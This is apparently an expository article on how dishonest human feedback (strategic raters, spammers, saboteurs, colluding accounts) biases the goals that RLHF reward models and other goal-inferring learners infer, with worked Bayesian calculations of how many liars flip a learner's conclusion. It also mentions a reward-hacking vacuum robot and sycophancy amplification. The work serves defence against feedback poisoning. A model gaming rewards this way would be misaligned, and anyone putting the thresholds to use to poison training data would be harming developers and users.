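# Dishonest human feedback: how it biases the goals a learner infers, and how the learner's trust changes the damage

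## How a learner infers goals from human signals, and what makes a signal dishonest

Human feedback to a learning system is dishonest when the person giving it knows that it doesn't match what they want or think. This matters for any system that infers its goals from people, such as household robots, recommender systems, and chatbots built on large language models. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those marks, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from false marks in the same way as from true ones, unless the developers have some way to discount them.

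### Why a system would infer goals

Instead of having a learner infer a goal from human signals, a designer could write the goal down, but people are bad at that. A goal here is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, called a reward, which is higher for outcomes the person likes better. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues that even a carefully written reward is only evidence about what its writer wants, and that people supply plenty of other evidence without meaning to.

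A learner that has to find out the goal usually represents its uncertainty with a *goal distribution*, which gives a probability for each goal that people might have. Suppose an assistant program orders lunch for an office whose staff want lunch to be either as cheap as possible (goal A) or as healthy as possible (goal B). Before anyone has reacted, the assistant gives each goal a probability of one half, which is its prior. When a colleague picks an expensive salad over a cheap pizza, the probability of B goes up. The new distribution is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next signal. At each point the assistant orders the lunch with the highest average score across the two goals, weighted by their probabilities.

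Most of what follows needs only two possible goals, though research systems handle more. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier experiments with around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$.

### Reading a signal as a noisy choice

A learner gets evidence about goals through different *signal channels*. A channel is one kind or source of evidence, and can be as narrow as one rater's comparisons.

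| Channel | In the lunch case | What the person chose from |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A colleague places the order herself | Every order she could have placed |
| Comparison | She picks one of two menus | The two menus |
| Rating | She gives lunch a thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval |
| Correction | She swaps the chips for fruit | Every change she could have made |
| Stated wish | She types "nothing fried, please" | Everything she might have typed |

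The last column uses an idea from Jeon and colleagues, who treat each of these signals as a *reward-rational choice*, meaning that the person picks, from a set of options, roughly the one that is best by their own goal. To use this, the learner needs to know the options and how to translate each one into its own behaviour, so that it can work out how much reward each brings. This is trivial when the options are two menus, but harder when somebody switches a robot off. The person could have pressed the button or left it alone, so the learner should conclude that they prefer "stop here" to "carry on with what you were doing". A thumbs down also takes some care to interpret, because people tend to punish behaviour that falls short of what they expected, so the learner should compare what it did with what the person expected it to do. The learner can get implicit options like these wrong, and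 it will then draw wrong conclusions about the goal even if everybody is honest.

"Roughly the best" has a standard formula. For a choice between $x$ and $y$, with rewards $r(x)$ and $r(y)$,

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\frac{e^{\beta r(x)}}{e^{\beta r(x)}+e^{\beta r(y)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies most reward models in RLHF. The chance of picking $x$ depends only on how much better $x$ is than the alternative. Say the salad is worth 2 more than the pizza to somebody with goal B. At $\beta=1$ that person picks the salad 88% of the time, and at $\beta=3$ almost always. At $\beta=0$ they pick it half the time. At $\beta=-1$ they pick it only 12% of the time, which is what you'd expect from someone who knows which lunch is better and deliberately chooses the other one.

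Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use exactly this scale for paid online raters. Each rater gets a separate $\beta$ between −1 and 1, where 1 is an ideal rater, 0 a spammer who clicks at random and −1 an adversary. (The scale isn't universal. In Crowd-BT, an older model that they compare with their own, a random clicker sits at one half.)

The learner can't observe how reliable a person really is, so it has to assume or estimate a value of $\beta$. *Trust* means that value. It decides how far a signal moves the goal distribution, because the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

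$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{choice})\;\propto\;P(\text{choice}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal}).$$

If trust is near zero, the salad pick is about as likely under A as under B, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it. As trust grows, the pick becomes stronger evidence, and in the limit the assistant rules out every goal under which another option would have been better. If trust is negative, the assistant treats the salad pick as evidence for the goal of cheap lunches. Problems arise when the assumed value of trust is far from the real one, and the next section calculates how far a false signal then moves the assistant's beliefs.

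To combine signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply the signals' probabilities, each with its own $\beta$. This is correct only if the signals are independent once the goal is fixed. Raters who coordinate or answer to the same boss break this condition. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a learner with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### The assumption that human and robot want the same thing

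The best-known reason to expect people to send informative signals comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set up as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the goal. Both players act, each observes the other's actions, and both receive the same payoff, which the human's goal determines. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither.

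In their example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.48 to the human and a staple 0.52, so on her own she would make two staples, worth 1.04. But a robot that starts with no idea of her preferences and assumes she is choosing as an expert would alone will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a fully cooperative human may act differently than she would alone. She isn't deceiving the robot; her demonstration helps it choose better, and both players gain.

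A dishonest human doesn't share the assistant's payoff. In the lunch case, suppose the assistant has to serve the whole office, where most of the staff want healthy food but one colleague, Ben, wants cheap food. The assistant's payoff depends on how well lunch suits everyone, while Ben's depends only on how well it suits him, so he can gain from a signal that makes the assistant do its job worse. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation, in which one robot acts for several people whose payoffs may differ widely, and points out that their strategic behaviour can get in the way of learning what they want. A hired rater who never eats the lunch has a different payoff, which is the fee.

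Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model full conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their motivating setting is computer security, where an attacker knows its target, a defender tries to infer it, and the attacker may act as if it had a different one. They note that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy can't form a posterior. This is because Bayes' rule requires the probability of each action under each goal, and those probabilities are the strategy. A learner that assumes a positive $\beta$ has in effect guessed the strategy, because it assumes that the person tries to pick the better option but sometimes slips.

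Allowing for human error is a much smaller change to a model than allowing for dishonesty. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally, but the human still teaches and the robot still interprets the human's actions as teaching. *AssistanceZero* likewise defines its game by a reward that both players share.

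### Misreports and their innocent neighbours

A *misreport* is a signal that the sender knows does not match their own preference or judgement. The learner cannot observe what the sender knows, and the same data can have several innocent causes.

A person can give a misleading signal by mistake. A colleague who wants healthy food might pick a salad over a pizza without realising that the dressing has more calories than the pizza. People can also disagree honestly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Their labels contradict each other, but both accurately reflect what the users prefer.

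Some people have no settled preference to misstate, so their answers are not lies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They looked at 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that in 25 the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. They argue that many other answers are judgements people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

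Careless feedback can be an error or a misreport. A tired rater who misreads an answer has made an error, but one who takes the fee and clicks without reading knows that the click isn't a judgement, so by the definition above it is a misreport. Researchers disagree on whether a rater must act with intent to count as a spammer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites one definition that requires intent and another that requires only random labels.

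They also show that these people are hard to identify from their answers alone. They ran common filtering methods on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers (19 of 123 raters in one, 40 of 207 in the other). The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers' answer patterns looked just like everybody else's, and removing more than about 5% of raters pushed the average label away from the true average of the non-spammers.

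### Motives, and whether the errors cancel

How much a misreport matters depends largely on whether other people's misreports cancel it. *Noise* is error that is independent from one signal to the next and averages to zero, while *bias* is error that leans in one direction on average. Suppose each rater's star rating is off by about one star in a random direction. The average of 100 such ratings is off by about 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01. If a tenth of the raters also add two stars on purpose, the average shifts by 0.2 in both crowds, and adding more raters from the same population won't remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters who work under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They don't yet have data showing that stress shifts ratings, but the statistical point holds for any cause. They add that errors correlated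 across raters reduce the number of independent observations, so even the noise averages out more slowly.

**Steering the outcome.** A strategic rater misreports in order to get a result they like better. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, give the standard measure of the temptation, which economists call regret:

$$\text{Regret}_i=\max_{\hat v_i}\,u_i(\hat v_i, v_{-i})-u_i(v_i, v_{-i}).$$

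Here $v_i$ is what person $i$ really wants, $\hat v_i$ is whatever they might report instead, $v_{-i}$ is everybody else's reports, and $u_i$ is how much $i$ benefits from the result. If regret is zero, person $i$ cannot gain by lying. Ben's regret is positive if he can get cheaper lunches by giving one star to salads he quite enjoyed. His errors all favour goal A, so they are bias. A colleague who exaggerates in favour of B will offset some of it, but the two would cancel exactly only by luck. An and Du also describe preference training as implicit voting, and in those terms Ben is voting tactically.

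People sometimes state preferences they don't hold because they feel public pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran named *preference falsification* in 1987. If the boss is keen on healthy eating, half the office may ask for salad when they want pizza. The pressure skews all their answers in the same direction, so asking more of them only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. Kuran also observed that people back up a false preference by misstating what they know. A colleague who claims to like salad may add that the pizza place is dirty, which gives the assistant two signals that look independent but come from the same pressure.

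A rater may score out of favour or retaliation, giving five stars to a caterer who is a cousin, or one star to a driver who was rude. This is also bias, but it is aimed at one supplier. It distorts the inferred goal only to the extent that the supplier is associated with a particular goal. If the cousin sells salads, for example, the learner counts the false stars as evidence for B.

**Sabotage.** A saboteur wants to make the result worse, whatever it is. The simplest method is to invert the ratings, which is one of the test cases in *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of rater behaviour. On a scale from 1 to $N$, a true rating of $y$ becomes $N-y+1$, so "Excellent" (5 out of 5) turns into "Very Bad" (1). A learner that has identified a saboteur this consistent can reverse the ratings and learn as much from them as from an honest rater's. Real cases, which later sections cover, are less consistent.

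A rater who wants only the fee has no stake in the outcome and may click at random. In comparisons between two options, random clicks are roughly noise. If 80% of honest raters prefer the salad and a fifth of all raters click at random, the salad's share falls to 74%. Random clicking doesn't reverse the order of the two options, but it pulls every result towards an even split, which makes preferences look weaker than they are. Adding more raters of the same mix won't correct this.

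Many lazy raters give nearly the same answer every time instead of clicking at random, as did most of the spammers that Fleisig and colleagues could reliably identify. Somebody who answers "No" whenever asked whether a text is harmful biases the labels towards "safe" without intending to. Inconsistent answers can also be biased in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored texts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

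## What a false signal does to the inferred goals: the calculation

With only two possible goals, the effect of a false signal is easy to calculate by hand. From here on, suppose that the office staff really want cheap lunches (goal A) and that every lie favours healthy ones (goal B).

### How far one signal moves the learner

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir gave an early method for inferring a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions and prior knowledge. With two goals, A and B, one number describes the whole distribution. The most convenient choice is the *log-odds* of A over B, the natural logarithm of $P(A)/P(B)$. It is 0 when the goals are equally likely, 2 when A's probability is 88%, and −2 when A's probability is 12%.

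On this scale Bayes' rule becomes addition. If somebody picks $x$ over $y$, then

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta_A)-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta_B),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\Delta_A$ is how much better $x$ is than $y$ under goal A, and $\Delta_B$ is the same gap under goal B.

Suppose somebody with goal A values the pizza 2 more than the salad, and somebody with goal B values the salad 2 more than the pizza. The goals then imply opposite gaps of the same size, $\Delta=2$. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$, the shift simplifies to $\beta\Delta$. Each pick of the pizza adds $2\beta$ to the log-odds and each pick of the salad subtracts $2\beta$. The formula is the same whether or not the person is honest, so trust multiplies the effect of a lie exactly as it multiplies the effect of a true report. An assistant that halves its trust in a channel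 halves both the harm from false signals and what it learns from true ones.

When the gaps are unequal, a lie in one direction can be much stronger than a lie in the other. Say people with goal B don't care which of two pizzas arrives, while for people with goal A the cheaper one is worth 2 more. Choosing the cheaper pizza can never add more than $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the log-odds of goal A over goal B, however much the learner trusts the choice, because people with goal B choose it half the time anyway. Choosing the more expensive one subtracts 1.4 at $\beta=1$ and 5.3 at $\beta=3$, and the shift keeps growing with trust. So a liar does the most harm with a choice that an honest person with the true goal would almost never make.

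In some of the methods that Jeon and colleagues survey, the learner trusts the human's choices completely. One false choice then permanently rules out the true goal, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

The damage also depends on the kind of signal. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two routes to the target ruled out only the goals in which walking on the rug is good. A single demonstration also ruled out goals in which getting the rug dirty is good or reaching the target is bad. So a false demonstration can wrongly rule out more goals than a false comparison can. Jeon and colleagues also propose that the learner choose which kind of feedback to request by calculating which would be most informative. That calculation relies on the assumed $\beta$. If two channels offer the same comparison, the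 more trusted one looks more informative, so excess trust would increase the effect of each lie and also lead the learner to ask the liar more often.

Two common ways to model trust in a particular rater differ in how much harm one lie can do. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) compares them. In the first, trust multiplies the reward gap, as above. In the second, the rater has a fixed chance $q$ of reporting the choice that the standard model predicts, and otherwise reports the opposite. With $\beta=1$, a lie about a comparison with a very large gap of 6 shifts the log-odds by 6 in the first version. In the second, with $q=0.9$, the same lie shifts them by 2.18, and no comparison can shift them by more than $\ln 9\approx2.20$. A designer who expects lies about comparisons with very large gaps has a reason to prefer the second version.

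### When two channels disagree

Suppose the assistant starts from an even prior and watches a few colleagues order for themselves. These demonstrations bring the log-odds of A over B to 2.0, which gives A a probability of 88%. The assistant then receives ratings, each favouring A or B. It assumes that a fraction $q$ of them are correct, so each rating moves the log-odds by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ towards the option it favours. In fact, all of the ratings are lies in favour of B.

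| Assumed reliability of ratings | Shift per rating | P(A) after one lie | Lies needed to put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.88 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.76 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0.07 | 1 |

At 90%, one lie outweighs everything the assistant learned from the demonstrations. At 60% it takes five, and only just, since five of them bring the log-odds to −0.03. The drawback of the lower setting is that an assistant with a mistaken belief of the same strength would need five honest ratings to correct it instead of one. (Too much trust and too little don't cost the same, which a later section takes up.)

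The change in belief matters because it changes what the assistant orders. Suppose pizza scores 2 under A and 0 under B, salad scores 0 under A and 2 under B, and soup scores 1.2 under both. Before the lie, the assistant orders pizza, which has an expected score of 1.76. After one lie at 90% assumed reliability, pizza's expected score drops to 0.90 and salad's rises to 1.10, so the assistant orders soup. Soup isn't the best order under either A or B, but it has the highest expected score when the assistant is almost evenly split between them.

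If the assistant responded to suspected lying by trusting both channels less, A wouldn't regain the lead in this example. Multiplying its trust in both channels by the same positive number $c$ makes the log-odds $c\,(2.0-2.197)=-0.197c$, which is negative for every $c$, so B always leads. Halving all trust moves P(A) from 0.45 to 0.475, and tripling it moves P(A) to 0.36. Which goal leads depends only on how much the assistant trusts ratings *relative to* demonstrations. The common factor changes how certain the assistant is, which can still change what it orders. At triple trust, the expected score of the salad rises to 1.29, and the assistant orders salad instead of soup.

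This result depends on the even prior. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 3 to 1 for A (log-odds of 1.10) and then receives evidence that favours B by a net 1.5. B now leads by 0.40. If the assistant halves its trust in everything, A leads by 0.35. Uniform distrust moves the assistant back towards its starting belief, which only helps if that belief was right. The result also depends on the shifts being proportional to trust. With unequal gaps, or with more than two goals, scaling all the trust values together can change which goal leads, despite an even prior.

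### Why more ratings don't wash out a one-sided lie

Since bias doesn't average out, what matters is how large a share of the raters has to lie before the wrong goal wins. Suppose a fraction $f$ of raters always report B, whatever they think, and honest raters report A with probability $p$. The overall share of reports for A is then $(1-f)\,p$. B comes out ahead once this share falls below half, which happens when

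$$f>1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

| Honest raters who report A | Share of one-sided liars that ties the result | Share of all labels they change |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.4% | 45% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 65% | 23.1% | 15% |
| 55% | 9.1% | 5% |
| 51% | 2.0% | 1% |

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of raters, and an honest majority isn't enough to stay below it: with honest raters split 55 to 45, a group that is 90% honest can still give the wrong answer. Close questions are the first to go. (The last column is smaller than the middle one because a liar's report only differs from an honest one when an honest rater would have said A.)

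Saboteurs who form an honest judgement and then report the opposite are much less able to reverse the order of the two goals. The share for A is then $p-f(2p-1)$, so they must make up more than half of the raters to reverse the order, whatever $p$ is. One-sided liars are more effective because all their reports favour the same goal.

More data can make things worse, because the assistant becomes more certain. Suppose A is the right answer and honest raters report it 80% of the time, but 40% of raters are liars who always report B, and the assistant assumes that all ratings are 80% reliable. A then gets 48% of the reports, so each rating moves the log-odds by 0.055 towards B on average. After 100 ratings, the total shift is 5.5, with a typical random fluctuation of 14, so the assistant may still favour A by chance. After 10,000 ratings, the shift is about 550 and the fluctuation only about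 140, so the assistant is practically certain of the wrong goal.

RLHF reward models usually estimate a single reward instead of a distribution, but they pick up the same bias. With enough data on one pair, the Bradley–Terry gap settles at $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of reports for A. Honest raters at 80% would produce a gap of 1.39. If 20% of raters are one-sided liars, the gap falls to 0.58, though A still ranks above B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) isolates this effect by assuming that the learner knows the exact choice probabilities, which removes sampling noise. A tilt among raters towards answers that agree with the user still shows up in the learned reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same kind of analysis to distressed raters, and also trace how the tilt changes the trained chatbot's probability of giving each answer. Neither analysis assumes that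 anyone lies, but a coordinated lie produces this sort of tilt.

Random errors look very different in experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from a noisy Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The relationship with scale kept the same square-root-logarithmic form, with a slightly looser fit. This makes sense because Bradley–Terry noise is heaviest on near-ties and still leaves the better option with more than half the expected votes on every pair. If 33.6% of raters had instead always reported B, they would have reversed the majority on every question where honest raters preferred A by less than about 75 to 25.

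Random errors still weaken a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 32.6%. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer did not fall in step with the gap, so a developer who only watches accuracy could miss the damage. The correlation between reward and answer length also rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

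How few liars it would take to change results in practice depends on how many real questions are close, and the evidence on this is indirect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) puts the rate in preference datasets at possibly over 20%. If honest raters departed from a shared preference at these rates on every question, one-sided liars would need to be about 18% of raters to reverse the results at the 39% rate, and 37.5% at the 20% rate. But the 2026 paper also notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so a smaller group of liars could reverse the results on those without changing the clear-cut ones.

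### Building the lie into the model

The learner can do better if its model includes the possibility of lying. Suppose an honest sender reports the true goal 95% of the time, but there's a 20% chance that the sender always reports B. The odds carried by each report are then

$$\frac{P(\text{says B}\mid B)}{P(\text{says B}\mid A)}=\frac{0.2+0.8\times0.95}{0.2+0.8\times0.05}=4,\qquad
\frac{P(\text{says A}\mid A)}{P(\text{says A}\mid B)}=\frac{0.8\times0.95}{0.8\times0.05}=19.$$

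A learner that ignored the possibility of lying would give both reports odds of 19 to 1. Once it allows for lying, a report of B gets odds of only 4 to 1, and these would rise only to 5 to 1 if honest senders never made mistakes. A report of A keeps its odds of 19 to 1 because it is a *statement against interest*, which the liar in this model never makes. Allowing for lies in this way is better than lowering trust in the whole channel, which would weaken both reports equally.

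When the same sender reports repeatedly, unanimous answers can be weaker evidence than mixed ones. Suppose a sender answers four separate comparisons, and honest mistakes are independent. If all four answers favour B, the combined odds for B are only 4.3 to 1, hardly more than after the first. If three favour B and one favours A, the odds for B are 361 to 1, because the single A proves that the sender isn't the kind who always says B, and the other three answers regain their full weight. A liar who knew this rule would occasionally answer A, which is one reason the next section is about how senders adapt to the trust they receive.

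People seem to discount predictable endorsements in a similar way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, modelled newspapers that endorse the Democrat if their information about the candidates is favourable enough. A left-leaning paper has a low threshold and a right-leaning paper a high one. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the normal density and distribution functions, the credibility of a Democratic endorsement from a paper with threshold $t$ is

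$$\frac{\phi(t)}{1-\Phi(t)}.$$

This is 0.29 for a paper one standard deviation to the left, 0.80 for a neutral one and 1.53 for a paper one standard deviation to the right. A statement against interest therefore counts for more here than the same statement from a neutral source, whereas in the 20% example it only keeps its honest weight. The difference comes from the assumed sender, because a right-leaning paper responds to evidence but needs a lot of it before backing a Democrat, while the liar who always says B doesn't respond to evidence. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) likewise argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased political adviser can warn a leader about a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

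Knight and Chiang tested their model on answers from 32,014 people surveyed around the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. Readers became more likely to support a candidate their newspaper had endorsed, but endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no effect. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements shifted voter preference by less than 1% and surprising ones by up to 3%. These effects are small, and voters know far more about their newspaper's politics than a learner usually knows about an anonymous rater.

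That lack of knowledge is the main difficulty with an explicit liar model. Suppose 48% of ratings favour A. If the assistant knows that 40% of raters always say B, it can divide 48% by the remaining 60% and infer that 80% of honest raters favour A. But the ratings alone can't distinguish this case from one in which nobody lied and a slight majority really wanted healthy food. In that second case, the correction would lead the assistant to pick the wrong goal.

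*Human irrationality* (2021) compared two learners on simulated people with various biases. One learner knew the bias, and the other always assumed ordinary noisy choice with $\beta=10$. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases. For example, one simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and took a route to a nearby reward, so the learner with the wrong model concluded that the better reward further away couldn't be worth much more. A liar's reports also come from a process that ordinary noisy choice doesn't describe, though these simulated people were biased rather than dishonest.

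Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a theoretical answer with a pessimistic and an optimistic half. In the pessimistic half, they prove that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there's a possible human who differs from the learner's model by as little as you like and yet leads it to a badly wrong reward. The squared error exceeds half of the largest possible value. Their construction is adversarial in that it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. In the optimistic half, they show that

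$$\text{expected squared reward error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average error in the human model},$$

where the model error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, then raising the value of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. In tests with several simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

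The bound doesn't apply to the liar who always says B, because that person's reports don't change with the goal and so no positive $c$ satisfies the condition. Milder distortions may satisfy it if the reports still vary with the goal, but a designer would have to check.

The result for flipped comparisons is more encouraging. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proves that, in the limit of unlimited data, training on flipped data has the same optimum as training on clean data if the learner correctly models the process that flips labels. The proof that the learner can quickly find this process also assumes that the learner starts with an accurate reward model or chatbot, so it still needs some trustworthy evidence.

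### Ten accounts, one liar

So far each liar has had one account. The distortion is much greater when one person controls several accounts, or several raters coordinate, and the learner still treats their reports as independent. At an assumed reliability of 90%, each report of B multiplies the odds by 9. Ten reports multiply them by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, even if the same person sent them all.

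To correct this, the learner can allow for a small chance $c$ that one liar controls the whole group and makes every account report B. After $n$ reports that all favour B, the odds for B are

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,0.9^n}{c+(1-c)\,0.1^n}.$$

| Reports, all for B | Odds if independent | Odds with a 1% chance of shared control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 729 | 67 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion | 13 |

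A 1% chance of collusion keeps the odds below 100 to 1, however many accounts join in. After the third report, each additional matching report lowers the odds, because unanimity becomes a sign of shared control. Twenty honest raters who are each right 90% of the time would all give the correct answer only about one time in eight.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in police line-ups. Based on eyewitness experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also allowed for a small chance that the whole line-up is flawed, for example because the fillers look nothing like the description, and that each witness therefore picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses,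 and ten are weaker evidence than three. With a failure rate of 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Gunn and colleagues suspect that real failure rates are higher than 1%.

Colluders can also gain trust at the expense of an honest dissenter. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, works through an example with three witnesses who are equally likely to lie. Two say they saw a white ball, and the third says it was black. The calculation gives an 83% probability that the first two saw what they reported, but only 76% for the third. This is sensible if the witnesses are independent. But if the first two agreed on their story beforehand, the learner now trusts the liars more than the honest witness.

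Allowing for collusion limits the damage but may not prevent it. The demonstrations in the lunch case favor A by odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. If the learner allows a 1% chance that the accounts are under shared control, ten colluding accounts still favor B by 36 to 1, so the learner concludes that B is more likely. At 20%, the ten accounts favor B by only 2.4 to 1, and A remains more likely. But the learner would discount ten honest raters who happened to agree by the same amount.

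### Keeping both goals open

All of these calculations multiply probabilities, which requires a good model of every channel. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask what a learner should do when channels conflict and nobody knows which model is wrong. In their example, Alice says that she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. One of these channels gives strong evidence for the wrong goal, but the learner can't tell which, because Alice may be saying "toast" to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat better and keep giving in to temptation.

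They argue that the learner should adopt a wider distribution that gives substantial weight to both possibilities. Bayes' rule doesn't do this automatically. In a simple version, each channel reports the true reward plus Gaussian noise, and the designer shows more trust in a channel by assuming a smaller standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 1 and the prior is flat, the posterior is centred halfway between the two reports and has a standard deviation of 0.71. Its width is the same whether the reports are identical or far apart, so the conflict doesn't make the learner any less certain.

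Their alternative is Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines the behaviour that the two rewards would produce:

1. Draw a random mixing proportion, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours in which about 30% come from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Infer the single reward that best explains this mixed set.
4. Repeat many times to build up a distribution of rewards.

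The result covers behaviour in between cake and toast. With the symmetric settings that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use, the two original behaviours are equally likely even if one reward has much larger numbers than the other, which protects against exaggeration. In a simulated kitchen, one reward favoured only cake and the other only toast, with the larger number on toast. Both dishes start from dough, so the best plan was to make dough and then wait for more information. An agent that added the rewards always made toast. MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to make the agent favour the larger reward, though they sometimes led it to do nothing.

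This caution hurts the user when the conflict comes from a lie. If the demand for toast is false, the agent should bake the cake, but it stops at the dough. A saboteur who only wants to delay the work therefore succeeds just by disagreeing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that the worst reward in the MIRD distribution performs exactly as badly as the worse of the two inputs, so the guarantee still allows complete obedience to the liar. The average loss is smaller. If the honest reward leads to behaviour worth 10 to the user and the false one to behaviour worth nothing, following a reward drawn at random from the distribution is worth 5 on average.

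Applied to the lunch case, equal weighting lowers P(A) from 0.88 to about 0.5 as soon as the ratings channel points to B. That's slightly better than the 0.45 from ordinary updating at 90% reliability, but worse than the 0.69 from a model that keeps the 90% figure for honest raters and adds a 20% chance that the rater always says B. The advantage of equal weighting over ordinary updating grows if the lies continue, because P(A) stays near 0.5 however many more false ratings arrive through that channel, while ordinary updating keeps pushing it towards zero.

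MIRD offers no such protection when both channels carry the same false signal. Without a conflict, it does not widen its distribution, and it is designed to preserve whatever the two inputs agree on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recognise this trade-off: the more a learner assumes its inputs are informative about good behaviour, the less robust it is when they are wrong.

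## What a self-interested person reports once the learner's trust is known

The liars in the last section followed fixed habits, such as always saying B. A strategic rater instead works out what the learner will do with each possible report and sends the one that leads to the best result for the rater. The learner's trust therefore affects what people report, as well as how far each report moves the learner.

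### When a lie costs nothing

Suppose the assistant has to decide what share of the office's lunches should be healthy. It tries to match the share of staff who want healthy food, and it starts out treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Dana, the office manager, knows the true share, but she would like the share of healthy lunches to be 10 percentage points higher because she thinks everyone should eat better. She can tell the assistant anything, and it can't check what she says.

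The true share is $\theta$, the share the assistant orders is $a$, and Dana's bias is $b$, which is 0.1 here. The assistant's loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and Dana's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a general version of this game, which economists call *cheap talk* because sending a message does not itself add to anyone's loss.

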